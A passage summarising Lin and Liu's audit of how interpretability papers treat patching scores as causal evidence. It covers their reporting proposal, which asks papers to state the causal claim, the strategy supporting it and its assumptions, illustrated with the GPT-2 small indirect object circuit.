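| Does it test whether they could be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of interpretability methods. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and one person coded it, so it can't show how common the problem is.

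In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The audit also reported that no paper had a section on its assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have known whether the full papers had one. They also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed any assumptions. The ten-paper audit, though smaller, is therefore better evidence on whether papers disclose their assumptions.

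Lin and Liu propose that a paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. This lets readers see which alternative circuits a study has excluded and which it has ruled out only by assumption, though it does not reduce the number of circuits that fit the evidence.

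Lin and Liu would list three assumptions for the indirect object circuit: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching does not activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The backup heads in GPT-2 small cast doubt on the second assumption.
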